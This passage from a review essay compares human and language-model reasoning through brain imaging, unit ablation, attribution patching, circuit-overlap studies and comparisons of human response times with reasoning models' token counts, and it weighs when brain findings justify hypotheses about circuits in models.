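Encoding models usually test how well a language model's activations predict brain activity, but not the reverse. Suppose a voxel's activity depends only on whether a conclusion is true, while a model's layer has one unit for this and another for the topic. The layer predicts the voxel perfectly, even though the voxel predicts only one of the two units. Adding a thousand unrelated units to the layer wouldn't lower its score, provided there were enough data to fit the weights.

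Muzellec and Kar used image-recognition networks to predict the activity of neurons in monkeys' visual cortex, and used the neurons to predict the activity of the networks' units. The networks predicted the neurons better than the neurons predicted the units. A good score on the usual test, predicting neurons from a network, therefore didn't mean that the two systems represented the same things.

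Researchers could try this with deduction using existing recordings, by predicting the activity of the models' units from Xiao and colleagues' voxel data. The scores would probably be lower in this direction even if people and models represented the same information, because noise in the voxels weakens any prediction based on them. Researchers would need to estimate that loss, for example by adding similar noise to a simulated system known to be a perfect match.

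### Problems on which explanations disagree

A more direct way to compare rival explanations is to choose problems where their predictions differ. In the Zuckerman Institute's *Why are Scientists Looking to Provoke Disagreement Among AI Models* (2026), the neuroscientist Nikolaus Kriegeskorte explains how this works for images. People and models classify ordinary handwritten digits almost perfectly, so their answers don't show which model works most like a person. Researchers therefore design ambiguous images that one model classifies as a 3 and another as a 7, and ask people what they see. Kriegeskorte thinks the approach could work for many other brain processes.

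Fodor and colleagues' swapped sentences follow the same principle, and a similar design would suit transitive inference. Suppose participants learn that Ann is taller than Bea, Bea is taller than Cora, Cora is taller than Dee, and Dee is taller than Eve. The three methods from the example of Ann, Bea and Cora would now give different results. If participants imagine the five women on a line, they should find it easier to compare two who are further apart. If they chain the premises, they should take longer when the comparison involves more premises. If they pick whoever is never described as shorter, they can answer only when one of the two is Ann.

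| Who is taller? | Imagined line | Chain of premises | Never described as shorter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ann or Eve | Easiest | Hardest | Ann |
| Bea or Dee | Harder | Easier | No answer |
| Bea or Cora | Hardest | Easiest | No answer |

If people reliably answer the questions about Bea, they can't just be picking whoever is never described as shorter, and the order of difficulty distinguishes the other two methods. Researchers could also build a dissimilarity matrix for each method and choose questions for which the matrices correlate as little as possible. They could first try thousands of candidate questions on language models, which doesn't require a scanner, and then record people's brain activity only for the questions on which different models predict different responses.

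## Testing brain-derived hypotheses by disabling units in language models

A match between brain recordings and a model's activations doesn't show that the model uses what the two have in common. To test this, researchers can disable part of the model and see which tasks it can no longer do. Findings about the human brain suggest what to look for. S.A. and G.S., the two men with severe aphasia, had lost most of their grammar but could still find rules and solve matrix problems. If a language model is organised similarly, disabling one set of units should damage its grammar and leave its reasoning intact, and disabling another set should do the reverse.

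### Running a localiser on a language model

In *The LLM Language Network*, AlKhamissi, Tuckute and colleagues (2025) applied the standard language localiser to 18 models. They gave each model 240 sentences and 240 lists of nonwords, and recorded each layer's output vector at the last token. They treated every number in these vectors as a unit, so one Llama model, with 32 layers and 4,096 numbers per vector, has 131,072 units. For each unit they computed a t-value, which is the difference between its average activations for sentences and for nonwords, divided by the uncertainty of that difference. They classified the 1 per cent of units with the highest t-values as the model's language units.

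They then ablated these units in ten models by setting their activations to zero and, as a control, ablated the same number of units chosen at random from the rest. Mistral-7B normally continues "The quick brown fox" with "jumps over the lazy dog". It still did so with the random units ablated, but produced "foxfool foolfoolfoolfool" with its language units ablated. Across the ten models, ablating language units amounting to just 0.125 per cent of all units clearly lowered scores on three language benchmarks, while ablating random units had little effect. The language units also responded more to sentences than to equations or computer code, as the human language network does.

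In *Are formal and functional linguistic mechanisms dissociated in language models?*, Hanna, Belinkov and Pezzelle (2025) doubt that these units form a language network. Some units in a model have activations up to 20 times larger than others in the same layer, and even rounding their values can ruin the model. Hanna and colleagues argue that localisers tend to select such units because of their size, and that setting them to zero would damage any ability. But size alone shouldn't affect a t-value, because multiplying a unit's activations by 20 multiplies both the difference and its uncertainty by 20. Localisers could still select a few of these units for other reasons, and a random 1 per cent of units would probably miss most of them. Replacing the activations with their average values, instead of zero, would be a gentler test.

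The comparison with aphasia has a bigger problem. A person who has lost language can still look at a matrix puzzle, but AlKhamissi and colleagues point out that a model without its language units can't understand its input, so it fails any task given in words. Their experiment shows that the models need these units for language, but it can't show that the models reason without them.

### Units for reasoning and social inference

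AlKhamissi and colleagues also tried to find counterparts of the multiple-demand and theory-of-mind networks in language models. For the multiple-demand network, they compared units' responses to hard and easy arithmetic problems. They then ablated the 1 per cent most responsive units and tested the models on 4,914 maths questions at five levels of difficulty. If these units function like the multiple-demand network, ablating them should reduce performance most on the hardest questions. This happened in three of the ten models.

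The stimuli for theory of mind were ten stories about false beliefs and ten about false photographs. In a typical false-belief story, Sally puts her marble in a basket and leaves, and Anne moves it to a box. Sally will look in the basket because she doesn't know about the move. In a false-photograph story, the outdated information is in a picture, map or sign. In four of the ten models, disabling the units that responded more to the belief stories caused a specific impairment in false-belief reasoning.

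These mixed results may partly reflect how the procedure selects units. It always takes the top 1 per cent, even if none of them is specialised. If no unit in the Llama model distinguished the two kinds of story, about 1,311 of its 131,072 units would still pass a one-sided test at the 1 per cent level by chance, which is as many as the procedure selects.

Jamaa, AlKhamissi and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Contrast Localizer for Identifying Causal Units in Social & Mathematical Tasks*, repeated the test with 11 language models and five models that also process images, with 3 to 90 billion parameters. They ablated the most responsive units, the least responsive units or random ones, and tested each ability on three benchmarks. The most responsive units didn't prove more important than the controls. On one maths benchmark, ablating the least responsive units did significantly more harm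 than ablating the most responsive. On all three theory-of-mind benchmarks, ablating the units selected by the maths localiser reduced accuracy more than ablating those selected by the theory-of-mind localiser.

The least responsive units may not have been a neutral control. If Jamaa and colleagues ranked units by the difference between their responses to hard and easy arithmetic, the lowest-ranked units responded more to easy arithmetic than to hard, and a model might well need them for maths. But this can't explain why disabling the most responsive units had no more effect than disabling random ones.

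One explanation is that the belief localiser removes the mechanism it is supposed to find. *Language Models Solve a Classic Theory-of-Mind Task Using Domain-General Mechanisms* (Sahin, Webb and Frankland, 2026) tested a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model on stories about beliefs, stories about photographs, and short Python programs. In Python, "b = a.copy()" keeps the old values of a list when the program later changes a, while "b = a" doesn't. All three tasks therefore require the model to detect whether a record still matches the current state. The researchers replaced the output of each attention head with its output on a different prompt and measured how the answer shifted. Mostly the same heads mattered for detecting a mismatch in all three tasks. The heads' effects correlated at 0.76 between beliefs and photographs, and at 0.90 between beliefs and code.

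Sahin and colleagues then changed the activations of 22 of these heads in the direction that separates outdated photographs from accurate ones. This changed the model's answers about beliefs slightly more than using the direction derived from belief stories. The transfer was weaker in other cases, so the tasks may also have mechanisms of their own. But if the heads respond similarly to outdated beliefs and outdated photographs, subtracting one response from the other will cancel much of their signal.

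The difference between the two kinds of story is also small in a model built to resemble the cortex. In *Discovering Functionally Selective Brain Regions with a Deep Topographic Multimodal Model*, AlKhamissi, Mehrer and colleagues (2026) arranged a model's units on a sheet and trained neighbouring units to respond alike. Localisers found clusters for language, demanding tasks and theory of mind, with selectivity scores of 1.39, 0.54 and 0.15. Suppressing units in the model's face-selective region nearly abolished its ability to identify faces, so a localiser can find units that a model needs. A similar experiment on the theory-of-mind cluster would show whether a localiser can still do so when selectivity is this weak.

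Using more stimuli helps only a little. In *On Emergent Social World Models*, Tsvilodub, Klumpp and colleagues (2026) had GPT-5 write 1,400 new stimuli modelled on four localisers that had worked in human scanners, to test whether models use the same units for theory of mind and pragmatics (working out what a speaker means beyond the literal words). In 20 models, ablating the theory-of-mind units lowered accuracy on both, by 0.25 for theory of mind and 0.30 for pragmatics on the scale of the researchers' statistical model. These drops were only 0.06 and 0.07 larger than those from ablating the least responsive units, so about three quarters of each drop didn't depend on how the units responded to the localiser.

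The damage wasn't specific to social tasks either. Tsvilodub and colleagues couldn't show that ablating the units hurt pragmatics more than ordinary language tasks. In the models they examined further, ablation impaired entity tracking, such as keeping track of which object is in which box, about as much as theory of mind. This fits Sahin and colleagues' result, since a model must track where the marble was and where it is now to predict where Sally will look.

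### Attribution patching

A localiser selects units by how they respond. In *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models*, Han, Andreas and colleagues (2026) instead selected neurons by their estimated effect on the answer. They studied only MLP neurons and used minimal pairs such as "86 + 15 =" and "86 + 16 =".

The direct way to measure a neuron's effect is to run the model on the first prompt, replace the neuron's activation with its value from the second, and see how much the model's preference for 101 falls. But the six models in the study have between 1.3 and 2.5 million of these neurons each, so every pair of prompts would require over a million runs. Attribution patching estimates all the effects together:

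1. The researchers run the model on both prompts and record each neuron's activation at the last token. Call it z for the original prompt and z′ for the alternative.
2. They compute L, the model's score for the original answer minus its score for the alternative answer. (These scores, called logits, are what the model converts into probabilities.)
3. They compute the gradient ∂L/∂z, which is how fast L changes as the neuron's activation changes. One backward pass through the model gives the gradients for all the neurons.
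4. They multiply the two quantities, so a neuron's score is (z − z′) × ∂L/∂z.
5. They add up each neuron's scores over all the pairs in a task and keep the top 0.1 per cent of neurons.

For example, suppose a neuron's activation is 3 on the first prompt and 1 on the second, and the gradient is 0.2. Its score is (3 − 1) × 0.2 = 0.4, so replacing its activation should lower L by about 0.4. Suppose another neuron's activation is 9 on the first prompt and 1 on the second, but its gradient is zero. Its score is zero. A localiser that compared activations on the two prompts would rank the second neuron higher, even though small changes to it have no effect on the answer.

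The estimate assumes that L changes linearly with the activation. If a neuron's effect levels off, its gradient can be close to zero even though replacing its activation would change the answer. Han and colleagues therefore used attribution patching to select neurons, then tested them by ablation.

### Neurons shared within and between domains

The experiment covered 46 tasks in four domains. The eight language tasks included making verbs agree with their subjects, and the 20 formal tasks covered arithmetic, logic and Python code. The nine physical tasks included judging whether an object would float, and the nine social tasks included judging how someone would feel after losing a competition. The six models had 24 to 123 billion parameters. For each model, the researchers kept only the tasks on which it got both versions of a problem right at least 60 per cent of the time. Guessing would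 get both right 25 per cent of the time.

The Jaccard index measures the overlap between two tasks as the number of neurons in both sets divided by the number in either. It averaged 12.9 per cent for tasks in the same domain and 3.0 per cent for tasks in different domains. An algorithm that grouped the tasks using only their overlaps largely recovered the four domains, scoring 0.78 on a scale where 1 is a perfect match and 0 is chance.

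To see what these percentages mean, suppose we pick two random sets of 1,000 neurons out of 1,000,000. Each neuron in the first set has a one in 1,000 chance of being in the second, so the sets share one neuron on average. That is one of the 1,999 different neurons in the two sets combined, an overlap of about 0.05 per cent. An overlap of 3.0 per cent would mean about 58 shared neurons, and 12.9 per cent about 229. Tasks from different domains share few of their most important neurons, but many more than expected by chance. Even tasks from the same domain share only a minority of these neurons.

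For the ablation test, Han and colleagues took the neurons they had selected for one task and disabled them while the model did another. They replaced the neurons' activations with those from the alternative version of the problem, rather than with zeros. For instance, when the model worked on 86 + 15, these neurons were given their activations for 86 + 16. Accuracy fell by an average of 25.9 percentage points when the two tasks came from the same domain and by 2.5 points when they didn't. The table shows the results by domain.

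| Domain | Overlap within domain | Overlap with other domains | Accuracy drop within domain | Accuracy drop in other domains |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Formal | 14.2% | 3.1% | 32.0 points | 3.0 points |
| Language | 9.9% | 1.0% | 20.4 points | 0.5 points |
| Physical | 12.7% | 4.7% | 16.0 points | 4.1 points |
| Social | 8.6% | 3.0% | 7.9 points | 2.0 points |

The two accuracy drops differed significantly for every domain except social reasoning. Formal reasoning also weighs heavily in the average of 25.9 points, because it supplies 380 of the 580 within-domain task combinations. If the four domains counted equally, the average would be 19.1 points. Many of the formal combinations pair similar tasks, such as adding two numbers and adding three, so it isn't surprising that these tasks use the same neurons. It is more informative that maths and computer code shared substantially more neurons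 than maths and physical reasoning did.

Han and colleagues conclude that the models' organisation mirrors the brain's. But they counted logic as a multiple-demand task, and in Kean and colleagues' experiment the multiple-demand network responded no more to modus tollens than to modus ponens. In people, the intuitive-physics areas also overlap with this network. Han and colleagues acknowledge that many of their tasks have not been tested in a scanner, so their domains are partly predictions about the brain. The overlaps in the models show that they group logic with arithmetic, but it is less clear that people do.

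### Why the studies disagree

The two 2025 localiser studies found little consistent evidence of units specialised for reasoning, while Han and colleagues found it in every model. The studies differ in several ways at once:

| Study | Units | Basis for selection | Ablation |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlKhamissi and colleagues | 1% of layer outputs | Difference in response | Set to zero |
| Jamaa and colleagues | 1% of layer outputs | Difference in response | Set to zero |
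| Tsvilodub and colleagues | Up to 1% of layer outputs | Difference in response | Set to zero |
| Han and colleagues | 0.1% of MLP neurons | Estimated effect on the answer | Replaced with values from the alternative problem |

Model size explains little of the disagreement. AlKhamissi and colleagues suggest that specialised units might appear only in models larger than the ones they tested, which had at most 13 billion parameters. But Jamaa and colleagues tested four of the six models that Han and colleagues used, including the 70-billion-parameter Llama and the 72-billion-parameter Qwen, and Tsvilodub and colleagues found no clear difference between small and large models.

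How units are selected probably matters more. Hard arithmetic problems tend to contain larger numbers than easy ones, so a localiser can select units that respond to the size of a number and have little to do with calculating. With ten stories in each condition, the conditions could also easily differ in wording by accident. Attribution patching avoids part of this problem because it gives a neuron a high score only if the neuron affects the choice between two answers. Han and colleagues also used hundreds or thousands of pairs for each task.

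The choice of which units to disable also matters. Each layer's output is the residual stream, so setting one of its numbers to zero removes a small part of what every earlier component has added, whatever that component does. Disabling an MLP neuron removes only what that neuron adds. Jamaa and colleagues themselves suggest that layer outputs may be too coarse for finding the parts of a model that do maths or social reasoning.

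The size of the effect also depends on the type of ablation. Han and colleagues repeated their test on the 32-billion-parameter Qwen model with two other methods, setting activations to zero and setting them to their average. Replacing the neurons' activations with values from the alternative problem lowered accuracy within the formal domain by 32.9 points, but setting them to zero lowered it by only 6.2. In the social domain, the drops were 5.6 and 1.5 points. The drops within a domain were still larger than those in other domains, so the pattern doesn't depend on the method. Replacement lowers accuracy more because values from the alternative problem push the model towards the wrong answer, while zeros only remove information. Jamaa and colleagues didn't find an effect, which is understandable if it is as small as 1.5 points.

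Minimal pairs may also make the domains look more separate than they are. A neuron that helps the model read the plus sign has about the same activation for 86 + 15 and 86 + 16, so its score is close to zero however much the model depends on it. Kean and colleagues' comparison of modus tollens with modus ponens had the same limitation. Han and colleagues' language neurons are those that distinguish, for example, "key" from "keys". Disabling them lowered accuracy in the other domains by less than half a point, while AlKhamissi and colleagues' models could no longer do any verbal task without their language units. These results can both be true if reasoning depends on many reading units that minimal pairs don't reveal.

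Han and colleagues counted only MLP neurons, so they could have missed further sharing between domains in the attention heads. The heads that Sahin and colleagues found serve both false beliefs and Python code, which belong to different domains in Han and colleagues' scheme. A model might have separate neurons for social and formal problems but use the same heads in both to compare old and current information.

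To find out how much each difference matters, researchers could take one model and one set of tasks, select one set of units with a localiser and another with attribution patching, and disable each set of units in both ways. They would have to keep the kind and number of units the same throughout.

### Vocabulary and the GPT-2 control

Tasks in the same domain also share vocabulary. Social problems mention people and feelings, while physical ones mention objects and materials. The two versions of a social problem often differ by a single emotional word, such as "won" versus "lost" or "lauded" versus "shamed". A neuron that detects whether a word is pleasant might therefore matter for several social tasks without doing any social reasoning.

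Han and colleagues tested this explanation by measuring the similarity of the tasks' prompts in four ways, from counting shared words to comparing sentence meanings, and grouping the tasks by each measure instead of by shared neurons. The best measure recovered the domains with a score of 0.39, compared with 0.78 for shared neurons. Tasks from the same domain also shared more neurons than the similarity of their prompts predicted. But this excess was much smaller after controlling for sentence meaning (0.14) than for any of the other three measures (0.38 to 0.47), so meaning probably explains part of the overlap.

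These controls cover the prompts but not the answers. The answers to all nine arithmetic tasks are numbers, in digits or words. Since the researchers measured activations at the last token before the answer, some of the shared neurons may simply make numbers more likely. Seven of the nine physical tasks also share a template with two worked examples, and their pairs often differ in far more than one respect. In one pair, a flashlight shines on "rough charcoal" in the original and on "the shiny steel blade of a kitchen knife" in the alternative. Such differences make it easier for neurons that respond to wording to score highly.

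The researchers' other control was GPT-2 small, which has 124 million parameters. It can represent the meanings of words about feelings and objects, so if vocabulary were enough to produce the four domains, GPT-2 should have them too. It got both versions right for 77 per cent of the language pairs, but only 3 per cent of the formal pairs, 5 per cent of the physical ones and 9 per cent of the social ones. Its neurons separated language from everything else but didn't clearly separate the three kinds of reasoning. Han and colleagues conclude that the modules appear only in models that can do the tasks.

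The contrast is less sharp than they suggest. They call GPT-2's effect an order of magnitude weaker than any large model's, but its standardised size was 0.37, and the smallest effect in a large model was 0.68. GPT-2's effect fell to 0.17 when they left out the language tasks. GPT-2 is also about 200 to 1,000 times smaller than the other models, and it usually gave the same answer to both versions of a reasoning problem. It may have neurons for emotional words that don't influence its answers. In a larger model, similar neurons could influence the answers and produce a social module based on vocabulary.

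A stronger test would vary the vocabulary and the reasoning separately. For example, researchers could replace "taller" in the problem about Ann, Bea and Cora with "heavier" or "kinder", which changes the domain of the words but not the inference. If the same neurons mattered in all three versions, their role would depend on the inference. If "kinder" engaged the neurons from the social tasks and "heavier" those from the physical tasks, vocabulary would explain more of the division into modules. In Tsvilodub and colleagues' stories about economic games, the story stays the same while the final question asks either what a player believes or how much money the player will get.

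### Comparing whole circuits for language and reasoning

Han and colleagues found that language tasks share neurons, but an earlier study by Hanna and colleagues, which looked for whole circuits, found much less sharing. They tested Mahowald and colleagues' distinction between formal linguistic competence, such as grammar and word forms, and functional competence, which includes reasoning, factual knowledge and keeping track of a situation. If models resemble the brain, the circuits for formal tasks should overlap with one another and be separate from those for functional tasks.

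The researchers studied five models with 2 to 8 billion parameters and mainly compared ten tasks, five of each type. They treated a circuit as a set of connections between attention heads and MLPs, and used a version of attribution patching to rank the connections. They then added connections in that order until the circuit was faithful enough to the full model. They defined faithfulness as

F = (score of the circuit − score on altered prompts) / (score of the full model − score on altered prompts)

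Hanna and colleagues measured faithfulness by running the model on the original prompt while giving every connection outside the circuit its values from an altered prompt. If the full model scores 4 on the original prompts and −4 on the altered ones, a circuit that scores 2.8 has a faithfulness of (2.8 + 4)/(4 + 4) = 0.85, the minimum they accepted. On average, the circuits needed between 0.7 and 3 per cent of the model's connections.

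The circuits for two formal tasks typically overlapped by 15 per cent, compared with 11 per cent for two functional tasks or for one of each. Random circuits of these sizes would overlap by at most about 1.5 per cent, so the overlap is well above chance, but the formal tasks are barely distinct as a group. Pure arithmetic and a task of repeating random tokens still overlapped with the formal tasks by 9 per cent on average, so the language in the functional tasks does not fully explain the overlap. Much of the overlap consisted of connections between MLPs that ran through all the layers.

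The groups became clearer when the researchers used one task's circuit to perform another task. The median faithfulness, or share of the model's performance that the circuit recovered, was 0.11 between two formal tasks and 0.14 between two functional ones, but only 0.01 to 0.05 across the two types. Even within a type, then, a circuit could barely do another task. Still, an algorithm that grouped tasks by these scores put all the formal tasks together, and the pattern was stronger for circuits made of individual units.

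The two studies probably disagree about language partly because they compared different portions of the model. Han and colleagues used only the top 0.1 per cent of neurons. With the top 5 per cent, they found an overlap of 14.1 per cent within domains and 10.2 per cent across them, which is close to Hanna and colleagues' result for circuits. A model may therefore have a few specialised neurons within a much larger set that many tasks share. Hanna and colleagues also put facts, arithmetic and situation tracking in one functional group, while Han and colleagues compared several kinds of reasoning separately.

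### Several circuits for one behaviour

In *All Circuits Lead to Rome*, Chen, Jin and colleagues (2026) found that a task can have more than one circuit, which makes comparisons of circuits harder to interpret. Their main example is a task that Hanna and colleagues also used. The model reads that Mary and John went shopping and that John gave someone a bottle of milk, and it has to name Mary as the recipient. The researchers searched GPT-2 for a small set of connections that could do the task with all other connections set to zero. They then repeated the search with a penalty for reusing connections from the first set.

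The two circuits had 1,158 and 1,289 connections and shared only 96, an overlap of 4.1 per cent. Random circuits of the same sizes would share about 46. Each circuit selected the right name every time. After 20 such searches, 7,382 connections had appeared in at least one circuit, but only 11 had appeared in every circuit.

Even a very small circuit can have parts that the model doesn't need. Chen and colleagues found a circuit of three connections that on its own gave the right answer 86.7 per cent of the time. Removing any one of the connections from the full model left its accuracy above 99 per cent, but removing any two reduced it to about 31 per cent. A researcher who disabled them one at a time would conclude that none of them mattered.

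Whether the full model uses all these circuits is less certain. Choosing which of about 32,500 connections to keep is a kind of training, and the search might assemble a working circuit from parts that do something else in the intact model. Chen and colleagues argue that the alternatives are active during normal operation, unlike backup components that take over only after damage. But their results for less flexible methods don't depend on the penalty. When they used a version of attribution patching that ranks connections, changing only the names in the prompts changed which circuit they found.

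This complicates the claim that tasks with different neurons use different mechanisms. Two circuits for the same task overlapped by 4.1 per cent, close to the 3.0 per cent that Han and colleagues found between domains. The numbers aren't directly comparable, because Chen and colleagues deliberately looked for different circuits and counted connections in a much smaller model. Han and colleagues applied one procedure to every task, and arbitrary choices among equivalent circuits wouldn't explain why their overlaps followed the domains so closely in all six models. But their percentages would be easier to judge if researchers also split one task's examples in half, selected neurons separately with each half and compared the two sets. The 12.9 per cent overlap between tasks in the same domain would be low if those two sets overlapped by 80 per cent, but close to the highest value the method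 could give if they overlapped by only 20 per cent.

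## When a brain finding justifies a hypothesis about a circuit

Han and colleagues looked in language models for divisions that neuroscientists had proposed for the brain. The reasoning behind such a search is that people solve a problem in a certain way, a language model solves the same problem, and so the model may solve it in the same way. This argument needs four premises:

1. The human finding is reliable, and it concerns a computation and not only a place in the brain.
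2. The model faces demands similar to those that people face.
3. Systems that face similar demands tend to arrive at similar solutions.
4. Researchers can restate the finding as a prediction about the model's units that an intervention could refute.

The first three are reasons to expect the hypothesis to be true, and the fourth makes it possible to find out.

### Places and computations

Suppose a study finds that reasoning by modus tollens activates two regions of the left frontal lobe. The location of these regions predicts nothing about a transformer, because its neurons have no meaningful location within a layer. Reordering the neurons of an MLP along with their weights wouldn't change the model's outputs. Before the finding can be used to predict anything about the model, someone must propose what the two regions compute.

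Vilas and colleagues see the same gap in interpretability, where many studies stop after locating the components that affect a behaviour. They cite research on how a GPT model recalls facts, which had located layers that carry facts. Intervening on those layers edited the facts less effectively than the researchers expected. Vilas and colleagues suspect that the researchers had misjudged what the layers do, because nobody had worked out step by step how the model produces its answer.

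They propose explaining a model at four levels, a scheme they adapt from neuroscience. Their example is a model that completes "The capital of France is":

- The computational problem is what the system does, and why. Here it receives a subject and a relation and has to supply the missing attribute, "Paris".
- The algorithm is the series of steps. One candidate boosts the words associated with "France" and those associated with "capital", combines the boosts and picks the word with the highest total.
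- The primitives are the basic operations that the steps use, such as a memory that detects a pattern and outputs whatever goes with it.
- The implementation is the set of parts that carry out these operations, such as particular MLP layers.

A brain finding can suggest something about a model at the first three levels, but at the fourth, brains and transformers have hardly any parts in common. Vilas and colleagues also want each level to constrain the others. For example, if a problem has more premises than a model has layers, the model can't solve it in a single pass with an algorithm that needs a separate layer for every premise.

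Some human findings describe the format of a representation as well as its location. Courellis and colleagues found that hippocampal activity marked a hidden reversal in a similar way for every picture, and researchers could test for the same format in a language model with the same kind of decoder. Most imaging studies report only where activity rises, but we can still learn something about computation when two tasks depend on different areas. If people can do one task without an area that another task needs, the first task doesn't require whatever that area computes. This inference needs evidence that the areas do different things, because the brain also uses separate areas for similar jobs. Areas on opposite sides of the brain control the left and right hands, though moving either hand probably involves much the same computation.

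### Whether people and models face similar demands

The same problem can place different demands on a person and a model. Someone working out whether Ann is taller than Cora has to keep the premises in mind, whereas a transformer's attention heads can attend to every earlier token. Mole and colleagues suggested that right frontal damage impairs some deductions because people have to hold several new relations in mind at once. If they are right, their finding gives little reason to expect a similar circuit in a transformer.

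The main evidence for similar demands comes from studies of effort. *The cost of thinking is similar between large reasoning models and humans* (de Varda, Fedorenko and colleagues, 2025) compares how long people spent on problems with how many tokens a reasoning model wrote before answering. According to MIT News' *The cost of thinking*, arithmetic took the least effort for both, and puzzles about transforming coloured grids took the most. *Effort as Ceiling, Not Dial* (Hu and Wang, 2026) reports the correlations between response time and token count for DeepSeek-R1. Among problems of the same type, the correlation averages 0.57, which means that token count accounts for about a third of the variation in people's response times within a type. The correlation between the averages for each type is 0.97, but it is based on only seven types.

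Three critical responses followed in 2026. Vankov and colleagues pointed out that models can write at length about "2 + 2", and suggested that the length of the text reflects a learned habit. Another critic doubted that the written steps reflect the computation behind the answer. Dujmović compared a bird and a car to argue that two systems with matching behaviour can have different mechanisms. Both take longer to cover longer distances, but the bird flaps its wings and the car turns its wheels.

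Hu and Wang tested whether the match depends on a model's effort. They gave six types of problem to two open-weight OpenAI models at low, medium and high effort settings. The correlations within types ranged from 0.24 to 0.91 and hardly changed with the setting, and the correlation between types stayed at about 0.89. However, the setting also barely changed how much the models wrote. On arithmetic, they produced about as many tokens at high effort as at low. Hu and Wang acknowledge that a stable correlation would be uninformative if the setting had no effect on length, and their statistical tests for a difference were inconclusive. They think the setting only caps the length of the text, while training determines how a model divides its tokens among problems. That is plausible, but the experiment can't show whether the match would hold under a real change in effort.

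Their arithmetic results are more informative. People took longer when a sum involved carrying, more numbers or more digits, and when they had to subtract instead of add. The models wrote more in the same cases in 47 of 48 comparisons, though these were 16 comparisons repeated at three nearly identical settings, so they aren't independent. Carrying clearly slowed people down when numbers were written as digits but not when they were written as words, and the larger model showed the same pattern. A general habit of writing at length wouldn't easily produce this. Hu and Wang also describe an earlier study of smaller models trained to imitate the written steps of reasoning models. The smaller models still wrote long chains of steps, but their average correlation with people's response times was 0.34, compared with 0.64 for the models they imitated.

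Arthur (2026), in *Thinking effort aligns between humans and reasoning models in abductive reasoning*, extended the comparison to abduction, which means choosing the best explanation for an observation. In one problem, Alec works at a renaissance fair, and later "they had to make it seem like part of the act". The better explanation is that Alec's phone rang during a performance, not that he jumped up in front of everyone. Arthur chose such problems because their form gives no clue to their difficulty. With syllogisms, a model might learn that certain forms are hard and simply write more about them.

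In the experiment, 120 people each answered 40 of the 160 problems. Longer problems took people longer to read, so Arthur removed the effect of length. The remaining correlations ranged from 0.23 to 0.55 for seven reasoning models. DeepSeek-V3, which isn't a reasoning model but was told to think step by step, had a correlation of 0.20. This was not significantly lower than the 0.33 for the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1, so the study doesn't establish that the correlation depends on training for reasoning.

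People and models also tended to fail on the same problems. People were right 82.5 per cent of the time on problems that R1 got right, and 47.8 per cent on those it got wrong. The second figure is slightly worse than guessing between two options, so some of these problems may have two plausible answers. Such ambiguity would slow almost any solver, whatever its method.

Even a perfect match in effort wouldn't identify the method. Two solvers could work through problems about height that have two to six premises. One goes through the premises once and takes 2, 3, 4, 5 and 6 steps. The other compares every premise with every other and takes 1, 3, 6, 10 and 15 steps. Their step counts correlate at 0.99 despite the different methods. In their replies to critics, De Varda and colleagues defend the match as a fact about what the problems require of a rational solver, not about the algorithm, and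 Arthur likewise writes that it isn't a thesis about mechanism. The effort studies therefore support the premise that people and models face similar demands, but offer little support for the premise that they arrive at similar solutions.

### Whether similar demands lead to similar solutions

In The Brown Daily Herald's *AI foundation models may revolutionize neuroscience, Brown researchers say* (2026), the computer scientist Ellie Pavlick says that brains and models are extremely unlikely to use identical processes, but also unlikely to have nothing in common. Octopus and vertebrate eyes have this kind of partial similarity. They evolved separately and both have a lens, presumably because both needed to focus light, but their retinas are wired differently. If reasoning is similar, brains and models should be more alike in their algorithms than in the parts that carry them out.

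Even the algorithms can differ between systems that perform the same task. Vilas and colleagues cite work by Zhong and colleagues, who trained small networks on the same arithmetic task and found that they learned different algorithms depending on the details of architecture and training. These networks had far more in common with one another than a transformer has with a brain.

Descriptions of a task can also leave out something that shaped the solution. The Transmitter's *Breaking the jar* describes a dead trout that surges upstream towards a rock, moved only by the swirling water and the mechanics of its body. An artificial network trained to control swimming might therefore perform computations that a fish's brain doesn't need. Limited memory could similarly shape how people reason, and a method that suits someone who can hold only a few relations in mind may have no advantage for a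 transformer.

A hypothesis doesn't have to be probable to be worth testing, since experiments on models are fairly cheap. But the brain finding has to make it more probable than it was before. Suppose that 60 per cent of the divisions that exist in the brain also exist in language models, compared with 40 per cent of those that don't exist in the brain. If neuroscientists are 70 per cent sure that a particular division exists in the brain, the probability of finding it in a model is

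0.7 × 0.6 + 0.3 × 0.4 = 0.54

If they gave even odds that the brain had this division, the probability would be 0.50. The finding has raised it by only four percentage points, because moderate doubt remains about the brain and the link between brains and models is weak. These numbers are invented, and nobody knows the real ones. Researchers could estimate them by testing many pairs of tasks in both people and models, including pairs that the brain does not separate.

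### From voxels and seconds to units and layers

To test a brain finding in a model, researchers have to choose which of the model's units it applies to. Voxels don't help with this choice because each one mixes the signals of many neurons. Two tasks that activate completely different voxels must also activate different neurons, but tasks that activate the same voxels may still use different neurons within them. Researchers can therefore make firmer predictions about a model when tasks are separate in the brain than when they overlap.

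A similar problem arises in language models, because one neuron can take part in several features. Two separate computations could therefore use the same neurons in different combinations, and disabling those neurons would damage both tasks. If a researcher predicts separate neurons, finds shared ones and then says the prediction was about combinations, the prediction becomes impossible to refute. Researchers therefore have to specify before the experiment whether they are predicting separate neurons or separate combinations of neurons.

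Timing in the brain is just as hard to map onto a model. Robinson and colleagues found that EEG data best matched the number of relations in a puzzle about four seconds after the puzzle appeared. The closest equivalent in a model might be a late layer in a single pass or a token halfway through a written chain of steps. The written steps look more like human thinking because they unfold over time, but they can be misleading. De Varda told MIT News that they often contain errors or nonsense even when the answer is right. Arthur cites a study in which meaningless filler tokens could replace written steps on some tasks.

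A prediction about the order of steps can carry over from brains to language models, for example that the model combines the premises before it processes the question. Researchers can test this across the layers of a model that answers immediately or across the tokens of one that writes out its steps, as long as they choose between the two in advance. They should also test prompts that put the question before the premises, because the order of the computation might otherwise follow the order of the text.

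Vilas and colleagues recommend severe tests, the philosophy of science term for tests that a false hypothesis would probably fail. If the hypothesis is that two tasks use separate circuits, researchers could build one small transformer with separate circuits for the tasks and another with a shared circuit, then check that they can tell the two models apart using their method.

### A test for separate deduction and induction circuits

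Deduction and induction are a good example because the human evidence suggests a division between them that existing studies of models haven't tested. Han and colleagues put all formal tasks into one domain, but those tasks shared only a minority of their most important neurons, so the domain could well contain further divisions.

The human finding is uncertain, however. Kean and colleagues' 2024 results suggest that a model would have separate circuits, and their 2025 results suggest that at least some would be shared, so the experiment should be able to detect either.

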